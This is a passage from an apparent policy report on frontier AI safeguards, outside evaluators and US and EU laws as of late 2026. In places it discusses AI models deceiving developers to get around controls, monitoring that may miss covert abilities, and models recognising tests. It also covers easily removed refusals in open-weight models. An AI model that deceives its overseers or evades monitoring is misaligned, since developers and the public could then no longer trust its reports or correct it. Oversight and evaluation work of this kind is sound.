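The refusals that remain in open-weight models have been weak. On BioTIER, even the best open-weight model refused fewer than half of the questions it should have refused. In cybersecurity, Britain's AISI and the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive tasks. The best hosted models show that developers could train stronger refusals, but users could still remove them from open-weight models.

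A company that builds a service on an open-weight model can add its own filters, but the free ones may not help much. The biology software company LatchBio tested existing open-source filters on 33 hazardous tasks and 40 legitimate ones, and reported in *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* that the filters didn't flag the hazardous tasks effectively. Better filters would protect such a service from misuse by its customers, but an attacker with a private copy of the model would have no reason to install them.

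AISI has warned that the growing cyber abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", as quoted in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. SecureBio argues that even the strongest safeguards on hosted models offer little practical security if capable, permissive open-weight models are freely available. It estimates the gap in ability between hosted and open-weight models at about four months.

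This is right about abilities that open-weight models already have, because an attacker can use the unprotected model. But safeguards on a hosted model keep its newest abilities from most attackers until open-weight models catch up. Four months is enough time to fix a lot of software, though probably not to develop and distribute a vaccine.

### What has become common practice

By late 2026, the leading American developers had adopted many of the same safeguards for their hosted models, which could matter if a court compares a developer's conduct with its competitors'. The Chinese open-weight developers have fewer safeguards available and have used those less.

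| Developer | Safeguards it has used in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Cyber and biology filters with a weaker model as a fallback; verification programmes in both fields; early access for defenders |
| OpenAI | Biology filters; vetted access for advanced cyber work; staged release; monitoring of the model's written reasoning |
| Google | Automatic biology refusals in its programming interface; a team that investigates suspicious activity |
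| Moonshot | Removal of cyberattack material from training data; a short period of hosted use before publishing the weights |

Trained refusals are the most common safeguard, although their strength varies greatly. Automatic blocking of dangerous biology requests is now normal at the three American companies. Trusted access has spread quickly. In February the Frontier Model Forum wrote that some developers were piloting it for cyber defence, and by November Anthropic was expanding programmes in two fields. All the major companies say they protect their model weights, but few outsiders can check this.

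Removing hazardous training data is still rare, at least as a measure that developers announce and test. Moonshot also published the score of a version trained without the removal, which few developers do. Comparing the two versions shows what the safeguard achieved, not just how the finished model performed, so it is more informative than most of what larger companies publish about the effect of their training.

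Access rules also differ between companies. SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* objects that companies are making these decisions largely on their own, and calls for a national standard under which unverified users wouldn't get advanced biological abilities by default. A shared standard would stop users rejected by one company from going to a less careful one. It would also make vetting mistakes more serious, since a student or small laboratory that was wrongly rejected would have nowhere else to go.

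A model's safeguards can become stronger or weaker within weeks. In the three months when SecureBio was finishing BioTIER, Gemini 3.1 Pro began refusing more dangerous questions, GPT-5.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20 began refusing fewer, and Claude Opus 4.8 hardly changed. A system card written at launch can't show these later changes, so someone investigating an incident should ask the developer which filters were running at the time, what they were catching, and what they were wrongly blocking.

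## Testing by outside evaluators and governments

Outside evaluators, such as METR, SecureBio and government institutes in Britain and the United States, can check a developer's evidence about its model. They can test an unreleased model only if the developer provides it, so their findings depend heavily on what the developer lets them see and publish.

### What an outside tester needs

Testers often have only the short gap between the end of training and the launch to do their work. SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5, which was enough time for question sets but not for a laboratory trial like Active Site's, which took eight weeks.

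Testers also need a version of the model with its safeguards, including trained refusals, removed, so they can see what an attacker could do after getting past them. They need the finished product to judge the safeguards themselves.

A tester who has only the model can't see how the developer trained it, what the company's own tests found, or what has gone wrong in use. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out an approach in which the company shows evaluators information too hazardous or commercially sensitive to publish, and the evaluators publish evidence and conclusions. Anthropic wants evaluators to have expertise in testing frontier models and no equity in the company they examine. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said repeatable tests matter too. If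 a test is repeatable, another evaluator can catch mistakes in it.

Evaluators also need freedom to publish. Suppose ten of them review a model, three find serious problems, and the company blocks those three reports. The public would see seven favourable reviews and be misled, even though each review was honest. Letting the company redact parts of a report does less damage than letting it block the whole report, provided the evaluator can disclose that something was removed and whether the conclusions depended on it.

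### What evaluators have received

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, and the materials Anthropic shared for these reviews have changed over time. Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It again provided an unredacted report for a review that METR (2026) published in March, and additional non-public materials for one that METR (2026) published in May.

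METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally. METR wrote that, except where the report noted it, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reported that six evaluators had moved into the company's offices and could publish their conclusions without facing a veto. EconoTimes noted that Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

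| Work | What the evaluator received | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Eight days with two versions of the model, with filters off but trained refusals on | Companies can remove confidential business information but not unfavourable findings |
| METR's review of misalignment risk, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but made no redactions |
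| METR's assessment of AI-assisted research, November 2026 | A private risk report and extensive other non-public data | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Evaluators had much better access for the November assessment than for the October review, but the public saw less of the evidence. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement for much of the argument.

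### What METR could establish about Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report has separate sections on misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers only misalignment. It provides almost no evidence about misuse, such as whether a criminal could get help with a weapon, because even a perfectly obedient model could be very dangerous if a criminal used it.

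The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low as of July 2026. They attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to the safeguards or alignment training. That main reason weakens as capabilities grow, so the conclusion is a poor guide to the risk from later models.

Reviewers who have only a report can check whether its evidence supports its conclusions. Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They could also compare the internal report with the public version, and examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

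The reviewers could not establish whether the report's evidence was accurate or complete, because they did not test the models or the monitoring software for this review. They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Anthropic acknowledges that its analysis may underestimate models' covert abilities and how often they recognise tests.

This doubt greatly reduces the value of a reassuring result. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that the risk is low, and the company's methods would indicate a low risk 95% of the time when the risk is low, but also 60% of the time when it is high. A reassuring report should then raise the reader's confidence only to about 93%. If the methods missed a high risk only 5% of the time, the same report should raise it to more than 99%.

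Greater access led to a sharper disagreement in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Even with greater access, researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain. Much of the private evidence had several plausible interpretations, and nobody yet knows how to measure well whether a model has crossed such a threshold.

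### Dependence on companies' goodwill

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejected the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also considered METR too thinly staffed and too close to the company. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees.

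Gyges is right about authority. Bank supervisors get their powers from the law and a bank can't dismiss them, whereas Anthropic's arrangement with METR is voluntary. A month after Gyges wrote, the October agreement removed the veto but left Anthropic in control of access.

The charge that METR is too close to be critical is weaker, because METR published harsh criticism of Anthropic's evidence in October, when the company still had a veto. But METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion, and readers don't yet know what would happen if METR found a problem serious enough to stop a profitable release.

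An evaluator that works with several companies depends less on any one of them. A government institute doesn't need a developer's business to survive, though it may still need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model.

### The British and American institutes

Britain's AISI tests models before release and publishes many of its findings, including in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). It has been fairly open about its own difficulties. It disclosed in its report on the Zero Energy cyber range that a setup mistake had made the range easier, and it has acknowledged an incident during its testing in which an AI system did not behave as intended.

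The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It is companies' main contact in the US government for AI testing. CAISI announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk.

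On 5 May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements let the government evaluate models before release, assess them again afterward, and do related research. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. Specialists from across government can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings, where testers could use secret knowledge of weapons and attackers that a private evaluator wouldn't have.

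By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that had not been released. The announcement described the aims as sharing information, encouraging voluntary improvements to products, and helping the government understand AI capabilities and international competition. It gave no results from the evaluations and mentioned no power to delay or block a release. CAISI can therefore warn a developer about a dangerous model, but outsiders have little way of knowing whether it did or how the developer responded.

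### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that created a separate review for models with advanced cyber abilities. Participation is voluntary, and the process has four steps:

1. Federal agencies develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities, and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is developing meets that threshold.
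3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose trusted partners to receive early access, partly so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The Treasury leads the work with the National Security Agency and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). They had 60 days to develop the classified process, or until 1 August by Morrison Foerster's calculation in *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

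The order also states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing, pre-clearance or permits for developing or releasing AI models, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Agencies therefore can't use the order to turn the voluntary review into a required approval, though Congress could still pass a licensing law.

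The text quoted in Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026) places the 30-day period before release to other trusted partners, who may have the model for some time before the public does. News reports often described the period less specifically, as a review before release. Because "up to 30 days" is a maximum, a developer that gave the government three days would still fit the description.

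An earlier outline had allowed the government 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Trump had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed the signing, saying he disliked "certain aspects". The change reportedly followed calls from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and technology executives, according to Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026).

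The shorter period is enough for most cyber tests, since GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy took less than a day. It is too short for a laboratory trial with novices, but the order's assessment doesn't cover biology. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify as a covered frontier model, so CAISI or a private evaluator would have to detect that danger.

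Developers had a serious commercial reason to oppose a 90-day review. If the review had started when OpenAI first warned about GPT-6 Astra, it would have delayed that model's release by about two months, half the lead that SecureBio estimates hosted models have over open-weight ones. The delay would also have given defenders among the trusted partners more time to prepare.

### A framework the public can't read

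On 4 August the White House discussed the finished framework with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, but did not plan to publish it, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only a select group of companies would know the details.

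Secrecy also causes problems for developers. Wilson Sonsini (2026), another law firm, noted that agencies will share assessment results with a developer only "as appropriate" and have no deadline for responding. A company has little chance of contesting a designation when the record is classified and the order doesn't define the standard. Davis Wright Tremaine added that the government could widen or narrow its review without telling the public.

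On 9 September, a coalition of advocates asked the president to publish the framework and argued that the government should develop it openly (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

The government has good reason to keep the cyber tests secret, but it could, without revealing them, disclose who decides whether a model is covered, how long a review takes and how a company can object.

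### The White House accord of 29 September 2026

The *Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities* is a voluntary agreement between the White House and six companies. Trump signed it with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft, which has an agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that the companies promised to put "robust internal controls" in place and to work with an "independent external auditor" who would assess whether the controls were working. Each company would also set up a board committee to evaluate reports from internal and external auditors. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) listed protections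 against unintended access to systems among the agreed standards.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Its text leaves open whether the steps will become law "over time". Amodei said at the time that the companies and the government were still discussing how to address the risks. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considered the agreement positive in many ways but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

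Anthropic describes the pledge as covering external "auditors or evaluators". An auditor checks whether a company meets a standard, while an evaluator investigates what a model can do and how dangerous it is. Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing was premature for the risk of losing control of AI, because researchers have no settled way to measure that risk and companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could verify. This objection applies less to biology and cyberattacks, where testers already have question sets, trials and cyber ranges. Even there, companies set their own thresholds, so an auditor can confirm that a company followed its rules without showing that the rules were strict enough.

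The original accord had no deadlines. The companies have since agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

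An auditor hired in December may have to wait a month for the standards to audit against, which the company being audited will write. The auditor has no deadline for finishing. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract, then release several models before anyone reported whether its controls worked.

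## What laws and bills require

The White House accord is voluntary, but California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require some of the same steps. Depending on the law, a developer may have to publish a safety plan, follow it, test its model, hire an independent auditor, take reasonable care to prevent harm, or hold back a model that is too dangerous. The table sorts the main texts by these requirements. It includes three federal bills, the SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts, that were before Congress or in draft in early December 2026.

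| Demand | Now law | Vetoed, replaced or only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a plan | California's SB 53, New York's amended RAISE Act, Illinois' SB 315 | SB 1047, the RAISE Act as first passed, the FRONTIER Act |
| Follow the plan | SB 53, the amended RAISE Act; the EU's Code of Practice, for companies that signed it | SB 1047, the RAISE Act as first passed |
| Test the model | The EU's AI Act | SB 1047, the RAISE Act as first passed, all three federal bills |
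| Have an independent audit | SB 315 | SB 1047, the FRONTIER Act |
| Take reasonable care, or a similar duty to reduce risk | The EU's AI Act | SB 1047, the RAISE Act as first passed, a duty of care under negotiation in the Senate |
| Hold back a dangerous model | The EU's Code of Practice, for companies that signed it | SB 1047, the RAISE Act as first passed; under all three federal bills, the government could block a release |

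American states have mostly enacted the demands at the top of the table and rejected those at the bottom. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills up to June 2026, found that the strictest bills failed, while more modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law.

### SB 1047

SB 1047 made all six demands. Under the enrolled text, the final version that went to the governor, a developer had to write a safety and security protocol before it started training. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the company had followed it. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything except training and evaluation, the developer then had to do four things:

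1. Assess whether the model was "reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm".
2. Record its tests and results in enough detail for other people to repeat them.
3. "Take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards" against such harm.
4. Take reasonable care to ensure that people could trace the model's actions back to it.

The California Legislature let developers choose their tests, but the tests had to assess whether an unreasonable risk of severe harm remained. If it did, the developer could not release the model.

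To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, how it compared with those of companies that had similarly powerful models, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. Under the bill, these considerations were "relevant but not conclusive", so a developer that matched its competitors could still have lost the case.

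From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked every year whether the developer was complying. The audit would have covered the reasonable-care duty and the ban on release, so the auditor would have had to consider how dangerous the model was as well as whether the company had completed its paperwork.

Under California's bill, the state would not have approved models before release. A developer would have had up to 30 days after a release to send the attorney general its first statement of compliance. But the attorney general could have sued for damages or asked a court to order the developer to stop.

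Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. The law firm Goodwin (2025) described SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53.

### SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers any developer that has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 operations, but most of its duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework that describes how they set capability thresholds, apply safeguards, use outside evaluators, protect unreleased weights and manage the risks of using a model inside the company.

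A developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially changed version. In that report, a large developer must summarise its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and state how much outside evaluators were involved. The report can be published on the day of release, which gives outsiders no time to object beforehand.

California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), requires developers to disclose their assessments, but it does not specify which tests to run, set a passing score, or ban the release of a dangerous model. For example, two companies might have equally capable models that might help criminals attack a port. One has promised in its framework to test cyber abilities on a simulated network, while the other has promised only a set of written questions. Only the first company would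 break the law by skipping the network test. The second could legally publish a reassuring score based on the questions alone.

The duty to follow the framework still lets the state enforce a company's safety promises. A company can weaken those promises by revising its framework, but it has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. That deadline could fall after the company has released the model that prompted the change.

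No frontier developer may make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers also may not make them about how they are following their frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. An attorney general could therefore compare a company's published summary of its tests with the full results.

SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, and to alert the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the incidents it covers involve injury, death or a catastrophe that has already begun. However, developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around controls, even if it has caused no harm, when the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic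 risk.

It is therefore unclear whether a developer would have to report an incident like the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, in which nobody was hurt. SB 1047 would have covered such a case more clearly, because it required developers to report a critical failure of their controls within 72 hours if the failure demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, whether or not anyone was injured.

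In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi (2026) argues that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect how the rest of the United States and other countries govern AI.

### How New York dropped its ban

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was closer to SB 1047. It too required appropriate safeguards and banned deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

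Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendment, which she signed in March 2026, replaced most of the original text with language based on SB 53. It removed the ban and the separate duty to put appropriate safeguards in place. It also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

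The original text would have made it illegal for a developer to release a model that it had concluded poses an unreasonable risk. The amended law allows the release if the developer follows its own framework and reports honestly. The release would be illegal only if the developer had promised in its framework to withhold such a model. The strictness of the law therefore depends partly on how much each company has promised.

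New York kept some requirements that are stronger than California's. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, rather than the 15 days California allows. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers and publish annual reports.

### Illinois' audits

Illinois' governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the Washington research institute AEI, groups it with the California and New York laws because all three centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Of the three states, only Illinois requires an independent audit every year.

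In California, a company could quietly skip a test it had promised, and the state might learn of it only from a whistleblower or an investigation. An annual audit gives someone outside the company a regular chance to check, but that check can come late. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra within 11 weeks of each other, so an annual auditor might not examine either release until customers had been using the models for months.

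### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union requires more than any American state does. Article 55 of its AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, unless the developer persuades the European Commission otherwise. Small companies and companies that publish their models' weights are not exempt.

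Article 55 gives these developers four duties:

- They must evaluate the model with standardised methods "reflecting the state of the art", and try to make it misbehave or cause harm.
- They must assess and reduce systemic risks from developing, selling or using the model.
- They must keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay.
- They must adequately protect the model, and the equipment it runs on, against cyberattack.

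The duties in Article 55 of the EU AI Act began on 2 August 2025. Article 55 is short, so most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and a company that signs can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that has not signed must still meet the duties in Article 55 and show in some other way that it does.

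#### What "state of the art" means

The Code describes the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. The standard therefore rises as testers improve their methods. A developer might have met it in 2023 with a multiple-choice biology test, but relying on one today would probably fall short because frontier models now score near the maximum on most such tests.

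The Code also lists kinds of evaluation a company might use, including question sets, practical tasks, adversarial testing and uplift studies with human participants, but it doesn't require the same tests for every model. Signatories generally must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they have searched and found nobody suitable.

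#### When a risk is acceptable

A company that has signed the Code must decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable before it goes ahead. It first defines measurable levels of risk, based at least partly on what the model can do. At least one level must be higher than the model has reached. The company then explains why risk below a certain level would be acceptable and adds a safety margin, because its tests and safeguards may be less reliable than they seem.

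For example, a developer might decide that its model would be unacceptably dangerous if it could complete 50% of a set of realistic cyberattacks. If the developer thinks its testers could have underestimated the model by ten percentage points, it should treat 40% as the limit. A model that completed 44% would then need stronger safeguards and a new assessment.

If the risk is not acceptable, the company has to reduce it, restrict the model, or keep it off the market. Companies made a similar promise in Seoul in 2024, but now a regulator can examine how they apply this requirement. The company still chooses the levels and the margin, so a regulator has to judge both whether those choices were sensible and whether the company stuck to them.

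The Code also covers some risks that California's law leaves out, such as the $700 million attack on a port. Every signatory must assess whether its models could help with cyberattacks, regardless of how much damage an attack would cause.

#### Enforcement since August 2026

These duties applied for a year before the Commission could penalise developers for breaching them. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a company to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model or have the company withdraw it from the European market. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, such as Claude Opus 4, have until August 2027 to comply.

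### Coverage and penalties

SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act covered companies mainly based on how much computing a model needed and what it cost. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act reserve their main duties for companies with high revenue. A new company could therefore raise several billion dollars from investors and train one of the world's most capable models, and California would require only a basic transparency report and incident reports because the company's revenue was still low.

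| Text | Developers covered | Maximum civil penalty | Enforcer | Date of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Those training a model with more than 10^26 operations, at a cost above $100 million | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30%, if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat | California's attorney general | None; vetoed in September 2024 |
| RAISE Act as first passed | Those that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing for such models | $10 million, then $30 million | New York's attorney general | None in this form; amended in March 2026 |
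| SB 53 | Those using more than 10^26 operations; main duties only above $500 million in revenue | $1 million per violation | California's attorney general | 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act as amended | Much the same as SB 53 | $1 million, then $3 million | New York's attorney general | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Those with models trained using more than 10^25 operations, in most cases | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
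| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version | Those using more than 10^26 operations, with more duties for larger companies | $1 million per violation per day | US attorney general and participating state attorneys general | None; not passed |

These penalties differ widely for a large company. Suppose a developer has annual revenue of $20 billion and spent $1 billion on computing to train a model. A first violation could cost it up to $100 million under SB 1047 and $600 million under the EU's AI Act. Under SB 53, the maximum for one violation is $1 million, which is 0.005% of this company's revenue. A company that broke SB 53 several times could owe more, but it would probably worry more about publicity and lawsuits than about the fine.

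### Federal proposals

Congress has not passed a law requiring developers to test frontier models or make them safe. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft includes sections on transparency, whistleblowers and audits by "independent verification organizations" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). It would also have overridden, for three years, state laws on developing AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). This could have suspended much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

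Obernolte and Trahan followed the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which went to House committees on 23 July with four more sponsors from both parties, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill sorts companies into three tiers:

- Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations has to publish transparency reports and report incidents.
- A large developer, with $50 million in revenue plus $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, also has to register, publish a safety framework and have an independent audit every year.
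- A very large developer, for which the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion, also has to hire a licensed verification organisation for continuing assessments. About five companies are in this tier.

The spending test makes it harder for a well-funded company with low sales to stay outside the law. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a developer's activities in an emergency involving imminent catastrophic risk. Congress's audit office would report each year on whether the verification organisations were independent of the AI industry.

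#### The Senate's duty of care

Republican senators Ted Cruz and John Thune and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a duty of care for AI companies. They wanted to make companies responsible for designing safe products and to give federal courts a role, according to *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 11 September 2026).

Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that, under one option senators were considering, the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Officials could then examine a company's evidence before any harm occurred. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI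 laws.

By the end of September, bipartisan Senate talks on an AI safety bill had stalled. "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill," Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. He said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election, in the final weeks of the current Congress.

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has a separate bill that would give the government 45 days of access to a model. The June executive order allows up to 30 days, and only if the developer agrees. Even 45 days would be too short for a laboratory trial like Active Site's.

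On the same day in October, a House Democrat published draft legislation to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, and the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a framework for dealing with catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

Anthropic had also drafted a federal bill, which leaked that month. AI safety advocates complained that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

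#### The bills of December 2026

The proposals then became much stricter. In early December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Main demand | Effect on state laws | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
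| Great American AI Act | Transparency and independent audits | Three-year override of laws on developing models | Discussion draft of June 2026, followed by the FRONTIER Act |
| Senate duty of care | Reasonable steps to prevent harm; government power to block unsafe models | Override of state AI laws | Talks at a standstill in late September |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Evaluation by independent organisations, with no binding federal safety standards | Stronger state laws survive | Trahan is sponsoring it without Obernolte, though the two are still talking |
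| MONITOR Act | Government approval before release | Stronger state laws survive | Senator Adam Schiff announced its introduction on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Government testing and safety standards that models must meet | Stronger state laws survive | Discussion draft, with sponsors from both parties |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them, a period that most American laws barely cover. The other two bills leave evaluation to independent organisations.

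Under the SAFE AI Act, the commerce secretary could also stop the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI has only voluntary agreements with developers today. The act would let it require them to limit how fast their models' capabilities grew and to keep people in meaningful control of AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

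The bill's sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, had published an outline on 19 November and were still asking experts for comments on the text. The announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), describes the bill as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. If Congress passed it in that form, Illinois could keep its annual audits, and New York could restore its ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk.

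The bill would give the commerce secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its requirements would start only after 18 months. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete grew at the rate AISI estimated in May, it would increase about fourteenfold in that time.

None of these bills is likely to become law in its current form before the end of the year. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed will lapse. Sponsors would then have to reintroduce their bills in the next Congress, which Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to control.

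## Whether "reasonable care" is definite enough to follow and enforce

Several of these texts depend on "reasonable care" or a similar phrase, which legislators borrowed from negligence law. Negligence is carelessness that injures someone else, and a victim who proves it in court can recover money. Judges have developed most of the rules case by case, and each American state has its own version.

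*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) considers negligence the only kind of injury law that clearly applies to AI developers today. Bryan Choi pointed out in Lawfare, a legal publication, that courts can hear such claims without a new statute. Developers therefore already have a duty of reasonable care. The dispute is over whether they can tell what it requires before something goes wrong.

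### How courts decide what was reasonable

Fathom, an organisation that works on AI policy, notes that taking a risk is negligent only if the risk is objectively unreasonable. To decide whether it is, courts consider whether the company could have foreseen the harm, what a precaution would have cost, and what similar companies did. The victim also has to show that the carelessness caused the harm.

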